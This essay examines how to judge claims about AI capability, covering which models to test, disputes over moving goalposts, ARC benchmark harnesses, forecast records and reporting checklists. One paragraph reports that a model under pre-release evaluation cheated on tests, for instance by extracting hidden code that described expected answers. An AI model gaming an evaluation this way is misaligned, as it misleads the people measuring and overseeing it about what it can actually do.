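Companies that sell AI plans benefit if people treat every bad result as a reason to buy a better plan. Shumer runs an AI company, HyperWrite, and his essay told readers to spend $20 a month and to follow his account for news of which model was best. Cowen appeared in *Tyler Cowen* (2024), part of OpenAI's launch material for o1, and said that as far as he could tell the model had a good answer to any economics question. Five months later he told readers to discount the views of people who did not know o1 pro.

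These connections are a reason to check what the two men say, but they don't make it false. The LessWrong user's retest of Marcus's tables would have come out the same whoever profited from it. Scott Sumner showed on Econlib that Cowen's praise can be checked too. o1 had written that measures of the money supply were once dependable guides to inflation, and Sumner replied that they never were. If he is right, o1 got an economics question partly wrong, and readers can judge that without knowing about the launch material.

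The objection about cost is harder to answer. A subscription that an American consultant barely notices is a serious expense for a teacher in much of the world. If only subscribers may criticize AI, most of the people it affects can't speak even about what happened to them. This is a good reason to reject Cowen's rule about speakers, but the rule about evidence still holds, because other people can run the test, as Sumner's readers did for him when he couldn't find o1.

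Companies can also give testers free access, but they may choose friendly testers, so it would be better if universities, newspapers and governments paid. The subscription may be the smallest cost of a serious test anyway. Epoch's experiment, for example, used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Price also matters to users because many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, as Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. The claim that AI can do a task may therefore be true but useless to a business that would lose money by using AI for it.

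### Which AI to test

| Question | What to test |
|---|---|
| Can AI do this at all? | The best public models, with a suitable reasoning mode and harness |
| Does it do this reliably? | The exact model, settings and harness that someone plans to rely on, over many runs |
| What do people typically get? | The version those people use, with their usual settings and prompts; for most home users, the free tier |
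| What effect does it have on work or society? | People using the AI they really have, compared with similar people without it |
| Where is AI heading? | Successive frontier models on the same tasks, plus free models to see how fast the gains reach everyone else |

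## Who is moving the goalposts

Critics and enthusiasts accuse each other of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success or failure after the result is known. Some late changes are fair. If a learner passes a driving test and the examiner then notices that the route had no intersections, the examiner can reasonably ask for another drive, because the first one tested less than it was supposed to. But it would be unfair to dismiss the pass by redefining real driving as reversing a trailer.

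Changing the standard is legitimate when the old test was flawed or didn't measure what the claim was about. It is evasive when someone's claim fails and they replace it without saying so. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether the person would have objected to the test if the result had gone the other way, and whether they admit what the old result showed.

### The charge against skeptics

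Some people accuse AI skeptics of calling each failure fundamental until a new model succeeds, then choosing another failure. The skeptics' record on mathematics gives this some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent mathematical progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy." By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus was badly wrong, but a wrong forecast is different from moving the goalposts, which he would be doing if he now claimed that mathematics had never mattered.

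When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks." He also pointed to ten tasks on which he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had made a bet at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them, though that may have changed since. His prediction alone looks like a new goalpost, but he and Brundage fixed the list of tasks 20 months before Astra came out.

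A milder case comes from CITP Blog's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation between the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell. One of them argues that AI systems lack common sense because they can't see outside the box they're in. An added note concedes that a newer kind of image generator no longer has the "elephant problem," but calls the lack of context a "broader issue." A broad claim still needs a test it could fail when its examples no longer hold, and the same speaker has one. The speaker plays rock-paper-scissors with every new chatbot, lets it move first, wins every round and asks it how. The chatbot usually answers with something about reading robot minds. It would pass if it pointed out that it had been moving first.

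The charge of moving the goalposts is often unfair because the skeptics are different people. If one critic complained about tables in 2025 and another complains about legal citations in 2026, neither has changed their standard.

### Does a harder test move the goalposts?

This argument gets most heated over the ARC tests, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that a system has never seen. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. But ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, had already launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and frontier models scored under 1 percent on it. An enthusiast could reasonably ask whether there will always be another test.

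ARC Prize had a reason besides difficulty for changing its test. On its *Leaderboard* page, it explains that the earlier versions measured "passive fluid intelligence," whereas the third tests whether an agent can adapt to new interactive environments. The agent gets a simple game with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt says the whole series aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

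ARC's makers also didn't promise that a high score would mean AGI. Zvi's *o3, Oh My* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who warned in December 2024 against making too much of o3's ARC results. Brown said that Chollet and his co-founder Mike Knoop had always been clear that beating ARC wouldn't mean AGI, but that some people assumed it would. ARC Prize has also kept to its old target. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 percent threshold in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, which unlocked the grand prize. The best team scored 91.25 percent, against 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner.

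So releasing ARC-AGI-3 was legitimate. But the ARC series is designed to find things that people can do and AI can't, and each new test will show a gap until its makers run out of them. A low score on the newest test shows that some gap remains, but is weak evidence of how large it is.

Some people who cite the tests are less careful than the makers. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats o3's score as "conclusive disconfirmation" of the idea that o3 was AGI, but says a human-level score would not have been evidence of human-level general intelligence. If failing a test is evidence against AGI, passing it has to be at least some evidence for AGI, even if passing is necessary but not sufficient. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system is AGI, that an AGI would pass with 95 percent probability,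 and that anything less would pass with 30 percent probability. A failure would lower the chance that the system is AGI to about 2 percent, and a pass would raise it to about 44 percent, which is still well short of proof.

### A dispute about the harness

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on how a model gets to remember what it has done.

| Model and date | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
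|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% (13.3% in OpenAI's own run) | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the older messages instead. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output.

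OpenAI had a stake in the result and changed the standard after a bad one, which is very suspicious. But its reason was specific and easy to check. A person playing a game remembers why they made their last move, so it's odd to test a model without that memory. ARC Prize then tested Astra with and without it in September and published both scores.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, makes the obvious objection. The harness clearly mattered a lot, but the headline goes too far. On ARC Prize's own harness, OpenAI's best score went from 7.8 percent with Sol to 62.7 with Astra. And preserving Sol's reasoning got it only to 38.3. (OpenAI and ARC Prize may not have used the same games, so this comparison is rough.)

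The score with the standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes, because the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Quoting Astra's 100 percent without mentioning the adapted harness oversells the model, but quoting only the 70.3 percent hides what it can do with a better memory.

### Did Cowen lower the bar?

Enthusiasts can also move the goalposts by making success easier. The standard example is Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). "I think it is AGI, seriously," he wrote on the day OpenAI released o3. He dismissed benchmarks as "blah blah blah" and suggested that AGI, like porn, might be something he knew when he saw it.

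Marcus replied the next day that Cowen had ignored existing definitions of AGI, including those of Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, who coined the term. The classic definition is roughly that AGI can do anything cognitive that a human can. He also said Cowen had given no argument for why o3 met his personal standard when earlier models had not. Marcus cited tests in which o3 got only about 87 percent of sums with fairly large numbers right, while a pocket calculator would get them all right.

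Marcus was right about the missing argument. But "lowering the bar" implies that Cowen had a higher one before, and his post doesn't state any. That's arguably worse, since nobody can show that o3 fell short of an unstated standard. In *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), Cowen wrote that he didn't mind if readers declined to call o3 AGI, and admitted that simple questions could trick it. But he maintained that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans, pretty much across the board." That claim is at least testable, and o3's score of 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 a few weeks later counts against "across the board."

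Ethan Mollick made a weaker but more useful claim than Cowen about the same model. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he wrote that he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the problems of defining it. But he thought people could credibly see them as "Jagged AGI," superhuman in enough areas to change how we work and live, yet unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to find out where they work. This claim is more useful because it leads readers to expect both successes and failures. It would be an evasion only if someone used "jagged" to excuse every failure of a system they had already declared to be AGI.

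A lower bar can be reasonable, even to someone who disagrees with it, if its supporters argue for it openly. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarizes a *Nature* article in which Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue for one. They define general intelligence as breadth and depth, without perfection, and conclude that human-level AI has arrived. Against the definition that Marcus favors, they ask "which human?" No single person can do everything that some human can do, so a standard that demands it would exclude every human too.

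### Does any failure ever count?

A more damaging accusation is that enthusiasts keep changing which system counts. In 2023 they answered a bad result by telling people to pay for GPT-4. By early 2025 they recommended the $200 plan, and by 2026 an agent. Anyone who has tried all of these can still be told that the AI companies have something better in the lab. If there is always another system to try, no failure can count as evidence against the claim that AI can do something, and the frontier norm is unfalsifiable.

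The sequence alone doesn't prove this. Each of those systems could do things that the previous one couldn't, and a claim about what AI can do in 2026 is about that year's models. The norm becomes unfalsifiable only if its defenders also excuse failures by the very model they named as the best. Scott Sumner's complaints about o1's economics essay and Epoch AI's experiment with training methods are good tests of whether they do. A defender who accepts these as failures is applying a falsifiable rule. One who answers that the next model will succeed may well be right, but is making a forecast and conceding that the current model can't do the task.

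Excuses about elicitation are harder to rule out, because there is always another prompt or tool to try. The remedy is to ask the defender, before the test, which model, settings and harness they would accept. OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 passes this kind of check reasonably well. OpenAI named two faults and fixed them, and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3 percent.

Unreleased models are a problem for the norm, though, because the paid model is not the most capable one. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. On December 2 Anthropic published an internal model's counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, an old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.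 According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Anyone with the training can check these proofs without access to the models, so the claim that "AI cannot solve famous open problems" is false regardless of what public models can do. But the companies decide which results to publish, and outsiders can't check how many other problems the same models failed to solve or how much the attempts cost. A result from an unreleased model can therefore disprove a claim that AI cannot do something, but it doesn't refute someone who has shown that every public model fails at their task.

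Even invited testers work under restrictions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied the final version, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public summary. METR also found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Its estimate of Sol's abilities depended heavily on how it treated these attempts, which is another reason to decide what counts as success before looking at the score. Marcus complained in September that enthusiasts had again got an early look at a new model and skeptics had not, and the companies could easily fix that.

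### Which way people have erred

Forecasts can show whether skeptics keep retreating, because they record expectations in advance. In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting) and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

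The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have done so in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. He thinks one of his mistakes was to treat a rise from 2 to 4 percent as small, when on a steady logarithmic trend it is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

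Forecasters have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted. By July they put the figure at about 75 percent. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Todd's scoring is decent evidence that "AI won't do this for decades" has lately been a bad bet. The evidence is weaker than the number of misses suggests, because many of them happened for the same reason. Progress sped up after 2024, and forecasters didn't expect that to last. The scoring also can't settle any single dispute. A lawyer who says in December 2026 that no public model does her research properly is talking about the present, and she may be right even if every forecast was too low. It also doesn't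 show which individuals have bad records. That requires going through one person's dated predictions, as Luu did in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Zitron, a prominent AI skeptic, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and its revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025. This fairly counts against Zitron as a forecaster of tech companies, but not against another skeptic who doubts that chatbots can count vowels.

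### Fixing the goalposts in advance

Mollick suggested the simplest remedy in July 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison. He advised people and organizations to keep an "impossibility list" of things their own experiments show AI definitely can't do today but can almost do, and to try the list again whenever a new model comes out. His example was that no AI could create a satisfying puzzle or mystery. The list reminds skeptics what they once called impossible and enthusiasts what still doesn't work. It needs a pass mark to do this well, since people may disagree about which mysteries are satisfying. Because it contains only near misses, it will also tend to make progress look fast.

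Researchers need a stricter standard. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose "Frontier Lag" audit found that most papers test outdated models, propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It is meant for the most common kind of study, which tests an existing model on a practical task, and it can supplement the reporting standards that medical journals already use. In their made-up example, a paper concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis." Both omit that the model tested was GPT-4o mini, with reasoning off and no tools or web search.

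The losses from these choices can compound. If nine choices each keep 90 percent of what the model could have done, and their effects are independent, the test captures only 39 percent (0.9 to the ninth power). Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that independence is a simplification, because a good choice in one place can make up for a bad one elsewhere. The checklist shows readers which settings the researchers used. Somebody can then test whether better settings would have changed a result, which the checklist alone can't show.

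Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, asks which conclusions go out of date. He examined 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026. At publication, the newest model each one tested was a median of 281 days old (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model family already had a public successor. Only seven identified the exact version of a model, and three reran their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the 40 himself for variety and coded them alone, so these numbers describe his collection, not the whole field.

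More usefully, he distinguishes a model's age from what he calls claim currency, meaning how well a conclusion still holds after models and tools have changed. Claims about what AI can or can't do become outdated quickly. Error patterns may persist even when scores improve, and findings about trust or how an office works may hold for years. So he recommends updating claims instead of whole papers. Researchers would say which kind of claim they are making, note any newer models when a journal accepts the paper, and retest a small set of informative cases if the conclusion could have changed. They would publish the update alongside the original result. Nobody has yet shown that a small retest predicts what a full one would find.

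Iacono also asks for what he calls dated grammar, which means writing "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z" instead of "LLMs achieve Z." He couldn't fully do this for his own paper, which he wrote in two days with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, because ChatGPT doesn't show the exact version. Ordinary users can give only the model name on the screen, the settings and the date, but that is still far more than most people give.

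A dated version of the claim "AI cannot do legal research" might read as follows. The example, including the model and the result, is invented.

> On December 1, 2026, we gave Portia 4, the most capable public model we could find, 50 research questions on Ohio tenancy law. We used the version dated November 12, with high reasoning and web search but without a paid legal database. An answer passed if it stated the rule correctly, cited the controlling statute or case, and contained no made-up citations. Before the test, we set the pass mark at 48 of 50. Portia 4 got 41. We will repeat the test when its successor comes out or on June 1, 2027, whichever comes first.

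An enthusiast can object that the model should have had the database, and the testers can add it and rerun the same questions. If the model then gets 49, they have to withdraw the claim for that setup. They may still think AI can't handle a real client's case, but they would have to present that as a new claim, with its own test.
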